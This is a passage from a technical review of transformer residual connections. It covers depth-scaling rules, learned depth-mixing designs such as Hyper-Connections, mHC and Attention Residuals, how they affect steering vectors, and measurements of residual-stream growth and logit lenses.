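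So the gain at ordinary depths seems real. The same paper's results are much less favourable for very deep models, where one would expect a cure for the curse of depth to matter most. In narrow models with 48 to 512 layers, the 1/√l rule made the loss worse beyond 96 layers, while plain pre-norm kept improving up to 256. Tuning the learning rate at each depth didn't fix this. DeepNorm improved at every depth. Srivastava and Kanan were promoting a rival method, but they tuned the learning rate, so the result is harder to attribute to a neglected baseline.

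The explanation for the gain is also in doubt. *IMU-1* describes the rule as rebalancing the layers so that deep ones have a proportional effect, but at initialization the rule reduces their relative effect further. Consider a simplified model with no embedding and one branch per layer, where each branch writes an uncorrelated vector whose length is proportional to what it reads. Without the rule, the 32nd branch adds a vector of length 1 to a stream of length √31, or 18 per cent of the stream. With the rule, it adds a vector of length 0.18 to a stream of length 2.0, or 9 per cent, because the rule shrinks the late branch more than the stream. By layer 512 the shares are 4.4 per cent without the rule and 1.7 per cent with it, which may be part of why very deep models perform poorly.

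Any extra use of deep layers would therefore have to come from training. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025), which is mainly about models that gain layers during training, also tested the 1/√l rule. On three measures of how much a model uses its later layers, the paper found no discernible benefit over an ordinary model. The rule seemed to concentrate computation in earlier layers.

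Srivastava and Kanan's own method, LayerRoPE, lets training choose the exponent. It multiplies what a branch reads, and separately what it writes, by

e^a · (l + 1)^b

where l now counts from 0, and a and b are learned numbers shared by all layers. (It also rotates the gain vector by an angle that depends on l.) The 1/√l rule corresponds to a = 0 and b = −½ on the input and no factor on the output. Training reduced what the branches read, in line with that rule, but amplified what they wrote. At 1.3 billion parameters the stream's variance was 4 to 100 times that of the model without LayerRoPE, and yet the method had the lowest loss at every size and matched pre-norm's loss with an estimated 3.4 times less compute. No independent group has had much time to check this October 2026 result. If it holds up, a large residual stream is not itself the problem.

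### Dividing the sum by √n

Reflection AI went the other way in Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, of which each token uses 23 billion. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a "depth-scaled residual connection" that divides the running sum by the square root of the number of terms in it. If h₁, h₂, … are the terms in order, then

x_n = (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_n)/√n

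A program doesn't need to keep the undivided sum. The previous stream x_(n−1) is the sum of the first n − 1 terms divided by √(n−1), so multiplying it by √(n−1) recovers that sum. Adding h_n and dividing by √n gives

x_n = √((n−1)/n) · x_(n−1) + h_n/√n

Every step therefore multiplies both the skip path and the new output by weights below 1. The embedding presumably counts as h₁, since the formula would otherwise multiply it by zero at the first step. Beam has 52 layers with two sublayers each, which makes 105 terms including the embedding.

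| n | Weight on the old stream | Weight on the new output |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.707 | 0.707 |
| 10 | 0.949 | 0.316 |
| 50 | 0.990 | 0.141 |
| 105 | 0.995 | 0.098 |

Each term in the stream shrinks at every later step, which offsets the increasing weight on old material. The second term, for example, enters with a weight of 0.707 and ends with 0.098, the same as the last term. The squares of the weights on old and new material always add up to 1, so the stream stays a constant size if its terms are equal in size and uncorrelated. If the average cosine between terms were 0.1, the stream would still grow to 3.4 times the size of a single term.

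Reflection AI points out that RMSNorm removes overall scale, which makes the connection a drop-in replacement for the plain sum. Each sublayer normalizes its input, so it receives the same vector and produces the same output whether or not the model has divided the stream by √n. With the same parameters, a model using the connection and one using the plain sum make the same predictions and have the same gradients, apart from rounding and the tiny constant inside the normalization. The connection therefore changes neither how much a branch contributes to the logits nor what the model learns. It keeps the stored numbers within a convenient range, which is most useful in low-precision arithmetic, though Beam keeps its stream in 32-bit numbers.

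Another choice in Beam does change the balance between terms. The model normalizes each sublayer's output before adding it, and the gains of those normalizations start at 1/√52, about 0.14. A sublayer therefore can't lengthen its output by enlarging its weight matrices; only the gain sets the length. The embedding's entries start at a typical size of 1/√5,120, about 0.014, so unless the model rescales the embedding, the first sublayer writes a vector about ten times as long. *Pangu Ultra* (2025) similarly uses depth to set the starting values of trainable output gains.

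Reflection AI tests changes to its recipe on a series of increasingly large models and treats a difference of less than 5 per cent in compute efficiency as noise. But its description of the depth-scaled connection includes no separate result, and in the introduction it credits Beam's even use of experts and bounded residual stream to residual scaling together with several load-balancing measures. Because the connection is equivalent to the plain sum, testing it alone should show almost no difference.

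### When the best learning rate does not move

CompleteP's 1/L multiplier is meant to let one learning rate serve models of any depth. In *Optimal Scaling Needs Optimal Norm*, Filatov, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a setting in which the learning rate transfers without this multiplier. They trained small Llama-style models with 2, 16 and 64 layers on about 270 million tokens each, using five learning rates from 1/16 to 1. They combined three ways of scaling the stream with three ways of scaling the initial weights.

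The first option for the residual stream was the plain sum. The second multiplied every branch by 1/(2N), as in CompleteP. The third also multiplied the skip path by (2N − 1)/(2N), so the embedding keeps 37 per cent of its weight after the 128 branches of the 64-layer model. The table shows the lowest loss for each option across all initializations and learning rates.

| Weights on skip path and branch | 2 layers | 16 layers | 64 layers |
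|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 4.09 | 3.73 | 3.60 |
| (2N − 1)/(2N) and 1/(2N) | 4.11 | 3.78 | 3.64 |
| 1 and 1/(2N) | 4.13 | 3.81 | 3.67 |

The best learning rate was 1/8 or 1/4 in every combination, and the plain sum had the lowest loss at every depth. Scaling the initial weights of the branches' output matrices by 1/√(2N), much as GPT-2 does, changed the loss by only 0.01 or 0.02. Neighbouring learning rates in the grid differed by a factor of two, so the experiments could have missed a small shift in the best rate with depth. Still, they give little reason to use a multiplier that raised the loss by 0.07 nats at 64 layers and had no detectable effect on the best learning rate.

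The optimizer probably explains much of the contrast with the CompleteP tests, which Dey and colleagues ran with Adam. Filatov and colleagues used Scion, which gives each update to a weight matrix a fixed size, measured by how much the update can stretch a vector. The matrices inside the branches start at a size of about 1, so at a learning rate of 1/4 a few steps are enough to outweigh the initial values. They also used no weight decay, which would have limited the matrices' growth. A multiplier shared by all branches changes only their size relative to the embedding, and the output matrices can compensate by growing. Zheng and colleagues trained with a variant of Muon, which is closely related to Scion, and their unscaled models also kept a fairly steady best learning rate. However, their 1/L models reached a lower loss, which the optimizer alone doesn't explain.

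Normalization is the other possible explanation. Filatov and colleagues normalized the input of every weight matrix, including those in the middle of a branch, so enlarging a branch's first matrix can't enlarge its output. They also tested a four-layer model without these extra normalizations, keeping the usual ones at the inputs of the branches and the output layer, plus one inside attention. The loss responded to the learning rate in the same way, but removing the normalization at the branch inputs made training diverge. This suggests that the ordinary pre-norm layout provides most of the stability, though a four-layer model can't show how the extra normalizations matter at 64 layers. Filatov and colleagues tried Adam only on the four-layer model and never with a branch multiplier, so nobody has yet changed the optimizer and the normalization separately in this comparison.

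### A multiplier in a released model

Some publicly downloadable models use fixed multipliers. The configuration file of IBM's Granite 3.0 8B (2024) lists a residual multiplier of 0.22. The code multiplies the output of every attention sublayer and MLP by this number before adding it to the stream. The value probably comes from MiniCPM, a family of small models released earlier that year, whose multiplier is 1.4 divided by the square root of the number of layers. Granite has 40 layers, for which this formula gives 0.221. If L is the number of branches, which is 80 in Granite, the multiplier is about twice 1/√L and far above 1/L.

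Granite's configuration also multiplies the embedding by 12, which, like a small branch multiplier, reduces the branches' contribution relative to the embedding. The configuration file can't show how much either number helped. The branch multiplier can still be edited after training, and changing it from 0.22 to 0.30 would give every head and MLP a component weight of about 1.36.

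## Training experiments with learned weights across depth

A fixed multiplier such as Granite's 0.22 shrinks a branch's output by the same factor for every layer that reads it later. **Depth mixing** lifts this restriction by giving each branch its own learned weight for every earlier output. Let v₀ be the embedding, vᵢ the output of branch i, and h_l the vector that branch l reads, before normalization. Then

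h_l = w(0→l) v₀ + w(1→l) v₁ + … + w(l−1→l) v_{l−1}

In an ordinary transformer, every weight is 1 and h_l is the residual stream. A model with 64 branches has 2,145 such weights, counting those for the output layer. The designs below differ mainly in where the weights come from and whether the model still keeps a running sum.

### DeepCrossAttention

Heddes, Fu and colleagues (2025) argue in *DeepCrossAttention* that a plain sum dilutes information, because a later layer can't pick out one useful early output from all the others. They trained a network of ten linear layers, each of rank 3, to return its input of 100 numbers. With plain residual connections, the network still made errors after 1,000 batches, while with learned depth weights it reached a very small error after training on a hundredth as many examples. The difference must be in how fast the networks learn, because a plain residual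 network with all its matrices set to zero returns its input exactly.

DeepCrossAttention (DCA) treats a whole layer, rather than a branch, as one source. Its simplest form has one learned weight per earlier layer. The weights start at 1, so training begins from an ordinary transformer. This much is the same as DenseFormer, which Matteo Pagliardini and colleagues proposed in 2024. Heddes and colleagues then give each entry c of the vector a separate weight, and add a part that depends on the text:

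w_c(i→l) = b_c(i→l) + ReLU(q_l · vᵢ)

Here b and the vector q_l are learned, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The full design computes three such mixtures for every attention sublayer, one each for the queries, keys and values. Attention compares the queries with the keys to score the tokens, then averages the values.

In six-layer models trained on LM1B, a corpus of about a billion words, perplexity was 18.96 without depth mixing. It fell to 18.67 with one weight per layer, 18.38 with one per entry, 18.33 with text-dependent weights and 18.00 with three mixtures. Making the weights depend on the text accounts for only 0.05 of the 0.96 total improvement.

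Google Research's *Supercharging transformer residual connections*, a summary from November 2026, repeats the paper's result that DCA reaches the same quality up to three times faster. That figure is for 24-layer models trained on LM1B. The version that reached the transformer's quality fastest mixes only four vectors: the embedding, the outputs of the last two layers, and the sum of everything in between. It processed 5.45 batches per second against the transformer's 8.30, but reached the transformer's final perplexity of 15.13 in 34 per cent of the time. It finished at 14.39, an improvement of 0.05 nats. Both models trained on 131 billion tokens, so they went over the same text many times. By the end the transformer's loss was probably falling very slowly, so that a small difference in loss corresponded to a large difference in training time.

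DCA's advantage was smaller in larger models. On C4, a web corpus, it lowered perplexity by 5.1 per cent at 75 million parameters and by 2.3 per cent at 449 million. Heddes and colleagues had expected less benefit in wider models, because their analysis of linear networks predicts that learned weights help most when the layers' combined rank is low.

### Several streams instead of one

DCA has to keep earlier outputs available, or at least some of them. Hyper-Connections, which Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Hyper-Connections*, developed at ByteDance, keep a fixed number n of residual streams instead. Let the rows of a matrix X_l be the streams before branch l. All of them start as copies of the embedding, and each branch then does the following:

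h_l = r_l X_l

v_l = F_l(h_l)

X_{l+1} = M_l X_l + p_l v_l

The n numbers in r_l set how much of each stream the branch reads, and the n numbers in p_l set how much of the branch's output goes into each stream. The n × n matrix M_l mixes the streams. After the last branch, the model sums the streams and predicts the next token as usual.

Following one output through these steps gives its weight for a later reader:

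w(i→l) = r_l M_{l−1} … M_{i+1} p_i

With four streams, 24 numbers per branch determine the weights for every pair of branches. The static version keeps these numbers fixed after training, while the dynamic version uses a small extra computation to adjust them for each token, based on what the streams contain.

Zhu and colleagues trained versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on 500 billion tokens. The validation loss was 2.811 for the ordinary model and 2.819, 2.802, 2.781 and 2.778 for dynamic Hyper-Connections with one, two, four and eight streams. A single stream already lets the model learn a weight for the skip path and another for each branch, but it did slightly worse than the ordinary model, so the benefit seems to come from keeping several differently weighted sums. In OLMoE, which has 7 billion parameters but uses only 1.3 billion for each token, four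 streams made training converge 1.8 times faster and raised accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, by 6 points.

### Mixing without amplification

The formula for w(i→l) contains a product of many mixing matrices, and Hyper-Connections do not limit the product's size. DeepSeek had this problem with a model of 27 billion parameters. *mHC* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports that the loss suddenly rose at around step 12,000 and that the gradients were unstable. The paper's remedy, manifold-constrained Hyper-Connections (mHC), requires every entry of M_l to be non-negative and every row and column to sum to 1.

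A case with two streams shows why this works. Suppose that one entry of the vector is 10 in the first stream and 2 in the second, and that every branch applies the same mixing matrix and writes nothing new:

| Rows of the mixing matrix | After 1 branch | After 5 branches |
|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7) | 7.6 and 4.4 | 6.04 and 5.96 |
| (1.1, 0.2) and (0.2, 1.1) | 11.4 and 4.2 | 24.6 and 19.9 |
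| (2, −1) and (−1, 2) | 18 and −6 | 978 and −966 |

Only the first matrix meets all the conditions. Its rows are non-negative and sum to 1, so each new value is a weighted average of the old ones and must lie between 2 and 10. Its columns also sum to 1, so the total stays at 12. A product of such matrices has the same properties, so the range and the total hold at any depth. In the second matrix, the rows and columns sum to 1.3, and after 30 branches the total would be about 2,600 times as large. In the third, the rows and columns sum to 1 but some entries are negative, so the difference between the streams triples at every branch while the total remains 12.

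These matrices preserve the average of the streams, although *Accelerating Birkhoff Projection for Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) credits them with preserving the average size of the signal. If one stream holds 1 and the other −1, mixing them equally leaves 0 in both. *cmHC* (2026) explains that the constraint prevents amplification, but differences between streams can still fade, as in the first row of the table, and new branch outputs have to restore them.

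To obtain such a matrix, the model computes unconstrained numbers, exponentiates them to make them positive, and then alternately rescales the columns and the rows. It does this 20 times. *oHC* (2026) notes that the result satisfies the constraint only approximately. Because the model rescales the rows last, they sum to 1 almost exactly, and the remaining error is in the columns.

Xie and colleagues measured amplification by multiplying the mixing matrices of successive branches and taking the largest row or column sum of the product. In the 27-billion-parameter model this gain peaked at about 3,000 without the constraint and at about 1.6 with it. The final training loss with mHC was 0.021 below that of the ordinary model. Both multi-stream models used four streams, and the scores, in per cent, were:

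| Benchmark | Ordinary | Hyper-Connections | mHC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 43.8 | 48.9 | 51.0 |
| DROP (reading with arithmetic) | 47.0 | 51.6 | 53.9 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 46.7 | 53.2 | 53.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a continuation) | 73.7 | 74.3 | 74.7 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 22.0 | 26.4 | 26.0 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 59.0 | 63.0 | 63.4 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 78.5 | 79.9 | 80.5 |
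| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 54.3 | 56.3 | 57.6 |
| Average | 53.1 | 56.7 | 57.6 |

Most of the improvement occurred without the constraint, despite the gain of 3,000. The constraint added 0.9 points on average and made training stable, which matters more in expensive runs. With DeepSeek's optimized code, mHC increased training time by 6.7 per cent.

In a separate ablation of unconstrained Hyper-Connections, learning the mixing matrices alone lowered the loss by 0.022. Learning the read and write weights as well increased the reduction to only 0.027.

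### Attention over earlier outputs

The Kimi Team (2026), in *Attention Residuals*, does away with the running sum. Attention normally decides how much a token reads from each earlier token, and here the same mechanism decides how much a branch reads from each earlier branch at the same token:

w(i→l) = exp(q_l · Norm(vᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(q_l · Norm(vⱼ))

The weights are positive, and they add up to 1 because the denominator sums over the embedding and all earlier outputs. For example, if three sources have scores of 0, 0 and 2, their weights are 0.11, 0.11 and 0.79. The outputs vᵢ depend on the text, while the learned vector q_l is the same for every text. Normalizing the outputs keeps a branch from getting a high weight merely because its output has a large norm.

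Training starts with q_l = 0, which makes all the weights equal. The branch then receives the average of the earlier outputs, whereas an ordinary branch receives their sum. Normalizing the input removes this difference in scale, so the untrained model computes the same thing as an ordinary transformer.

Keeping every output takes a lot of memory and communication when a model is spread over many chips. Block Attention Residuals therefore add up the outputs within each block of consecutive branches and apply attention to the block sums. The Kimi Team used this version in its largest test, which trained a model with 48 billion parameters (3 billion active per token) on 1.4 trillion tokens. The model's 54 branches form nine blocks, so attention weighs at most ten sources, including the embedding.

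The model scored higher than its ordinary counterpart on 14 of 15 benchmarks and tied on MMLU-Pro. MMLU rose from 73.5 to 74.6, MATH from 53.5 to 57.1, and the programming test HumanEval from 59.1 to 62.2. The largest gain was on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, where the score rose from 36.9 to 44.4. That test has only 198 questions, so the gain amounts to about 15 more correct answers.

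The Kimi Team's other headline figure, an advantage equal to 1.25 times as much compute, comes from separate runs with smaller models. The team trained five sizes, with 194 to 528 million active parameters, and fitted a curve of loss against compute for each version. At the largest compute budget, the curves give a loss of 1.692 for the block version and 1.714 for the ordinary model, which would need 1.25 times the compute to match the block version. The team chose the learning rates and other settings to suit the ordinary model, so the comparison may understate the advantage.

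In a 16-layer model, most branches gave the highest weight to the output just before them. The embedding kept some weight throughout, and a few branches gave weight to much earlier outputs. These long-range connections seem to matter most. Full Attention Residuals lowered the loss from 1.766 to 1.737, but a version limited to the embedding and the last eight outputs lowered it only to 1.764.

More than half of the gain did not require text-dependent weights, since learned weights that were the same for every text lowered the loss to 1.749. The Kimi Team also tested DenseFormer, found no gain (1.767), and took this as evidence that weights need to depend on the input. But the team's 1.749 result suggests that DenseFormer failed to lower the loss for some other reason.

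### Do the weights collapse?

Luo, Cai and Hu (2026) argue in *Delta Attention Residuals* that attention across depth loses its ability to select in deep models. They treat the running sum after each layer as a source. Neighbouring sums in a deep model share nearly all their terms, so they get nearly equal scores and weights. In a 28-layer model, the largest weight fell to about 0.2 in the deep layers. They call this "routing collapse", though 0.2 is still well above the 0.036 that each of 28 sources would get under equal weighting.

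Their remedy is to use the change that each branch or block made (the "delta") as the source, and to add the weighted result to an ordinary residual stream x_l:

h_l = x_l + Σ w(i→l) vᵢ

The largest weight was then about 0.6. The table gives the perplexity of models trained for 10,000 steps, using block-level deltas:

| Parameters | Ordinary | Attention Residuals, as reimplemented | Deltas |
|---|---|---|---|
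| 220 million | 38.71 | 37.39 | 37.08 |
| 533 million | 32.00 | 31.75 | 31.16 |
| 1.04 billion | 29.70 | 31.76 | 29.19 |
| 7.57 billion | 17.43 | 18.58 | 16.00 |

The poor results in the middle column don't count against the Kimi Team's design for Attention Residuals, because its formula already takes individual outputs as sources. *Dual Attention Residuals* (2026) restates the formula that way. Luo and colleagues wrote their own version because, they say, the original implementation wasn't public. When they put it into a trained Qwen3-0.6B, the loss immediately rose from 2.8 to 3.96, which they attribute to averaging the running sums. With individual outputs and equal starting weights, the model would have behaved as before, since averaging and adding are equivalent after normalization. The collapse therefore probably comes from using running sums, and the advice to use deltas matches the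 Kimi Team's design.

Luo and colleagues changed the sources and also added the result to an ordinary stream, so their comparison can't separate the effect of one change from that of the other. Their runs were also short. They trained the 7.57-billion-parameter models on 1.3 billion tokens, while the Kimi Team trained its smallest model on 38.7 billion. Luo and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, which averaged 55.6 per cent accuracy across eight benchmarks with deltas and 55.0 without. The whole difference comes from one benchmark, ARC-Easy.

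### Results from other groups

The best independent evidence for mHC and Attention Residuals comes from a competitor. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals*, trained both designs from scratch alongside an ordinary model and their own method. These are the average scores on 12 benchmarks:

| Total parameters | Ordinary | mHC | Attention Residuals |
|---|---|---|---|
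| 18 billion | 37.5 | 41.7 | 41.8 |
| 28 billion | 44.6 | 47.4 | 49.4 |

Across four model sizes, mHC performed as well as an ordinary model trained with an estimated 1.30 times as much compute. The estimate for Attention Residuals was 1.35 times, close to the Kimi Team's 1.25. Results on individual benchmarks were less consistent. DeepSeek's largest gain was 7.2 points on BBH, but the gains on BBH here were 1.3 and 1.9 points, and mHC scored below the ordinary model on HumanEval at both sizes.

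The Kimi Team also trained a simplified mHC at its five smaller sizes. It lowered the loss by 0.019 to 0.026, and its loss was always within 0.006 of that of Block Attention Residuals. The two designs may provide largely the same benefit, since Qin and colleagues gained little by combining them. Their 10-billion-parameter model had a loss of 1.898 with neither design, 1.867 with Attention Residuals alone and 1.861 with both.

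DeepSeek's comparison supports the original Hyper-Connections, as does a small test by Heddes and colleagues, in which Hyper-Connections lowered perplexity from 18.96 to 18.63. The 1.8-fold speedup is ByteDance's own figure, and the threefold speedup for DCA is Google's. These figures aren't directly comparable with 1.25 or 1.35, because DCA's measures time on a small corpus and ByteDance's measures progress within a single pair of runs. DenseFormer produced a gain in Google's tests but not in the Kimi Team's.

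The evidence for newer variants so far comes from their developers. Qin and colleagues report a compute advantage of 1.58 for their method, which gives each branch several sets of depth weights. *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026), which also uses several sets, reports better results than Hyper-Connections at three model sizes. The Kimi Team had tried a related idea, using separate weights for different parts of the vector, which raised the loss from 1.746 to 1.752.

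Both main designs, mHC and Attention Residuals, are used in very large models. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about model architectures, says that DeepSeek V4-Pro and V4-Flash use mHC with four streams. Qin and colleagues say that Kimi K3 uses Attention Residuals. This adoption shows that the designs can be trained at that scale, but it doesn't measure how much they contribute.

### What happens to an added vector

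In a standard model, a steering vector s added before some branch stays in the stream with a weight of 1 through to the output layer. Later branches may react to it but can remove it only by writing its opposite. Depth mixing changes this. The predictions below are inferred from each design's update rules, not from steering experiments.

**Attention Residuals** have no running sum in which s could persist. Adding s to the input of one branch affects later branches only through the change in that branch's output. Adding s to a stored output vᵢ has a more lasting effect, because every later branch then receives w(i→l) · s, a fraction of s that varies with the branch and the text. The addition also changes the weight itself, which depends on the direction of vᵢ + s. At high strength, that direction approaches the direction of s, so the weight levels off while the added vector keeps growing.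 Doubling the steering strength therefore may not double the effect, even on the input of the next branch.

A simple way to reproduce standard steering is to add s to the input of every later branch and of the output layer. The strength would need adjusting because these inputs are weighted averages, which are usually shorter than a sum. In the block version, s can also be added to the running sum of the current block. It stays there unchanged until the block ends, and after that it gets the same weight as the whole block.

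**DCA** also builds each input from stored outputs, so a vector added to one input disappears in the same way. If the vector is added to a stored output instead, the separate weights for each entry can change its direction as well as its length, so it could represent a different behaviour when it reaches a later layer.

Hyper-Connections mix streams by multiplying each whole stream by a single number, so each stream ends up holding some multiple of the steering vector s. Without the constraint, that multiple can be negative, which reverses the steering. For example, if one adds s to the first stream, the matrix with rows (2, −1) and (−1, 2) puts −s into the second. The multiple can also be large. With the gain of 3,000 in DeepSeek's model, a modest addition could become enormous in some streams. One would therefore have to measure the matrices before choosing a sensible strength, or even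 the right sign.

**mHC** is much more predictable. Suppose s is added to only the first stream, using the earlier matrix with rows (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7). The two streams hold 1 and 0 times s at first, then 0.7 and 0.3, then 0.58 and 0.42, and eventually half each. The total stays at or close to 1, because the columns sum to approximately 1. If s is added to both streams, each still holds exactly 1 times s after any number of branches, because the rows sum to 1. This remains true when s changes the mixing matrices, since the model forces the rows of the new matrices to sum to 1 as well. How strongly a branch reads s still depends on its read weights, but these apply equally to everything else in the streams. Adding the same vector to all streams should therefore be the closest equivalent to standard steering.

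**Delta Attention Residuals** keep an ordinary residual stream, which carries s forward with a weight of 1. In the block version, a delta is the change in the stream over a block, so a vector added inside a block also becomes part of a source, and later branches read it a second time.

Scaling a component in the full version of Attention Residuals can change the weights that later branches give to earlier outputs, a problem that doesn't arise in a standard model because it has no such weights. If a whole branch output is multiplied by 2, normalization removes the factor before the model computes the scores, so later branches keep the same weights at first and receive exactly twice as much of that output. A factor of −1 also reverses the sign of the score, so a source that a branch had favoured may lose most of its weight. Scaling a single head changes the direction of the attention output,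 so the weights shift even when the factor is positive.

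## Measurements of what each layer contributes in trained models

How much a component weight or a steering vector can change the output depends partly on what the residual stream already contains. One can measure those contents by running a trained model on ordinary text and recording the stream after every layer.

### How fast the stream grows

Heimersheim and Turner (2023), in *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, measured the norm of the residual stream (its length as a vector) at each layer and token in a range of language models. In most models, the norm grew by a roughly constant percentage per layer over long stretches, which appeared as straight lines on a logarithmic plot. In GPT2-XL, which has 48 layers, it grew by about 4.5 per cent per layer between layers 5 and 41. At that rate, the norm is about 4.9 times as large at layer 41 as at layer 5.

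Layer outputs of equal length can't produce this pattern. Even if they all pointed the same way, the stream would grow by 20 per cent from layer 5 to layer 6 and by only 2.5 per cent from layer 40 to layer 41. Later branches must therefore produce longer vectors, although normalization gives every branch an input of standard size. Heimersheim and Turner considered two explanations. Later layers may have larger weights, or some property of the stream that survives normalization, such as the number of different features in it, may lengthen their outputs.

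In attention heads, the matrix that determines how a head transforms what it reads grew with depth at about the same rate as the attention outputs. When MLPs in every layer were given random vectors of a standard size, their outputs grew exponentially from layer 30 to layer 43, at the same rate as in normal use, although the inputs contained no information about depth. Both results suggest that the growth is largely built into the weights. However, neither test reproduced the actual sizes. The combined response of the attention heads to a random vector was five times as long as the real output, and random vectors activated four times as many MLP neurons as real ones. The MLP weights, examined separately, also did not grow at the expected rate, so the mechanism in the MLPs is only partly clear.

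The direction of an output also affects how much it lengthens the stream. An output parallel to the stream lengthens it by 4.5 per cent if it is 4.5 per cent as long as the stream, but a perpendicular output must be 30 per cent as long to have the same effect. When Heimersheim and Turner added the measured sizes as if the outputs were uncorrelated with the stream, they calculated far less growth than they had measured, so the outputs must point partly along the stream.

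Their preferred explanation for why training produces this growth is that deleting old material is hard. If the stream at one token is exactly twice the stream at another, normalization makes the two identical, so an MLP writes the same vector at both tokens. A vector that exactly cancels a feature in the smaller stream therefore removes only half of it in the larger one. Writing new material with a larger norm avoids the problem by making the old material relatively small wherever it is. This explanation is plausible, but the tests concern how the growth happens and don't establish that it serves this purpose.

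Whatever makes the residual stream's norm grow, the growth reduces the relative size of what early layers wrote. If no later layer reinforces a vector written at layer 5 of GPT2-XL, its share of the norm falls by a factor of almost five by layer 41, and each branch along the way reads a smaller share than the last. This pattern isn't universal. The norm grew faster than exponentially in very small models, and it fell over part of the network in some of EleutherAI's models.

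### The same update on a long and a short stream

Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, point out that normalization also makes a layer's additions to the residual stream hard to control. A layer receives the direction of the stream at each token but not its length, so it can learn only what size of update suits the average token. The same update has much less effect on a longer stream. An update of length 5, perpendicular to the stream, turns a stream of length 10 by 27 degrees but a stream of length 50 by only 6.

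The norm of the residual stream can differ greatly between tokens. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, report that in Llama-3.1-8B the norm at the first position peaks at layer 2, at 310 times the normal value. A fixed vector added at every position would be tiny relative to the stream there. According to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), training does not remove such outliers because the stream's norm has little influence on what the next block computes, though it does affect the gradients.

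Figliolia and Millidge remove the dependence on length by rescaling each layer's output in proportion to the current stream and keeping only the part perpendicular to it. They trained models with 18 to 40 layers and the same number of parameters. The total angle through which the stream turned grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers with the new design, but more slowly than that in ordinary models. The new design also had lower loss at every depth, and its advantage was largest in the deepest models. These results fit the idea that dilution wastes late layers, but the design also adds learned gates that adjust each update to the text, which could explain part of the improvement.

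### Small updates can still matter

Gahtan and colleagues measured the average size of a layer's update relative to the stream after that layer. The last column below gives the ratio expected if every layer wrote an uncorrelated vector of the same length and the embedding were negligible.

| Model | Layers | Measured ratio | Equal, uncorrelated updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 0.54 | 0.47 |
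| OLMo-2-1B | 16 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 32 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 40 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 64 | 0.18 | 0.23 |

So most of the decline with depth is to be expected from adding more terms to a sum. The close match is partly luck, since real updates are unequal and correlated. Gahtan and colleagues found considerable similarity between the updates of neighbouring layers. They also averaged the stream over each passage, which hides differences between tokens.

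They warn against the common mistake of treating a low "effective depth" as evidence that a model hardly uses its layers. Their measure summarizes how similar the stream is at different layers. For a 64-layer model, it would be 64 if the 64 states had nothing in common and 1 if they were all the same. In the same data, Qwen3.5-27B has a value of about 1.3, but even 64 completely unrelated updates of equal size would give only 1.97, because successive sums share most of their terms. Models with random weights have similarly low values.

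*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) measures the update each layer makes to the residual stream in Llama 3.1 70B, mostly on ten school mathematics problems. The size of the updates relative to the stream was fairly steady in the first half of the network, dropped sharply near the middle and rose again in the last few layers. Updates tended to point against the stream in much of the first half, which suggests that they were erasing material, but at the point where their size dropped they changed direction and tended to reinforce the stream through the second half.

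Csordás and colleagues then skipped one layer at a time. Skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on the layers after it and almost none on the predictions for later tokens. For the token being predicted, however, the late layers were about as important as the early ones. This seems to conflict with the evidence for the curse of depth, in which deleting a late layer often left exam accuracy unchanged, but the measures differ. Csordás and colleagues recorded the largest change in the output probabilities over all positions and prompts, while accuracy is an average and changes only when the model picks a different answer. The results could both hold if a late layer strongly affects the predictions for only a few tokens.

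### Reading the stream before the last layer

The usual way to find out when a prediction forms is the **logit lens**, which a blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. It applies the final normalization and the unembedding to the stream at an earlier layer l, as if the network ended there:

logit_l(t) = u(t) · Norm(x_l)

In the two-token example from the first section, the stream is (1, 1) after the embedding, (4, 1) after attention and (4, 3) after the MLP. The lens gives token A a probability of 0.50, then 0.74, then 0.57, which is the model's actual output probability. Attention raises the probability of A, and the MLP reverses part of the increase.

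In Llama 3.1 70B, Csordás and colleagues compared the lens's prediction at each layer with the final one. From about the middle of the network, the two distributions began to converge and their five most likely tokens overlapped much more. Together with the layer-skipping results, this suggests that the second half of the network mainly refines the current prediction. They also trained linear maps between a shallow and a deep Qwen model and found that layers at the same relative depth corresponded best, which suggests that the deeper model performs a similar computation in smaller steps.

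The logit lens assumes that middle layers represent tokens in the same directions as the output layer does. If they use other directions, it can give nonsense even when the information is present. The **tuned lens**, which Nora Belrose and colleagues proposed in 2023, therefore learns a correction for each layer:

logit_l(t) = u(t) · Norm(A_l x_l + b_l)

Training fits the matrix A_l and the vector b_l so that the result matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. Gahtan and colleagues cite this work for the finding that predictions improve steadily from layer to layer. The correction makes the reading more accurate, but the tuned lens then shows what a fitted map can predict from the stream at layer l. The model's later layers may reach the answer differently.

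A more basic objection applies to both lenses and to steering. Hewitt, in *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, accepts that the stream is the sum of the sublayers' outputs, but denies that this makes it a linear function of the model's input or of an earlier layer. Suppose one adds a vector v after layer q. If the network were linear in the relevant sense, one could predict the change at the last layer with a simple formula. In fact the change is

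v + Σ (zⱼ′ − zⱼ)

where the sum runs over all later branches, zⱼ is a branch's original output and zⱼ′ its output after the addition. The vector v itself arrives unchanged, but nothing in the architecture limits how strongly or in which direction the other terms respond. They pass through normalizations and MLPs, and attention also brings in changes from other positions.

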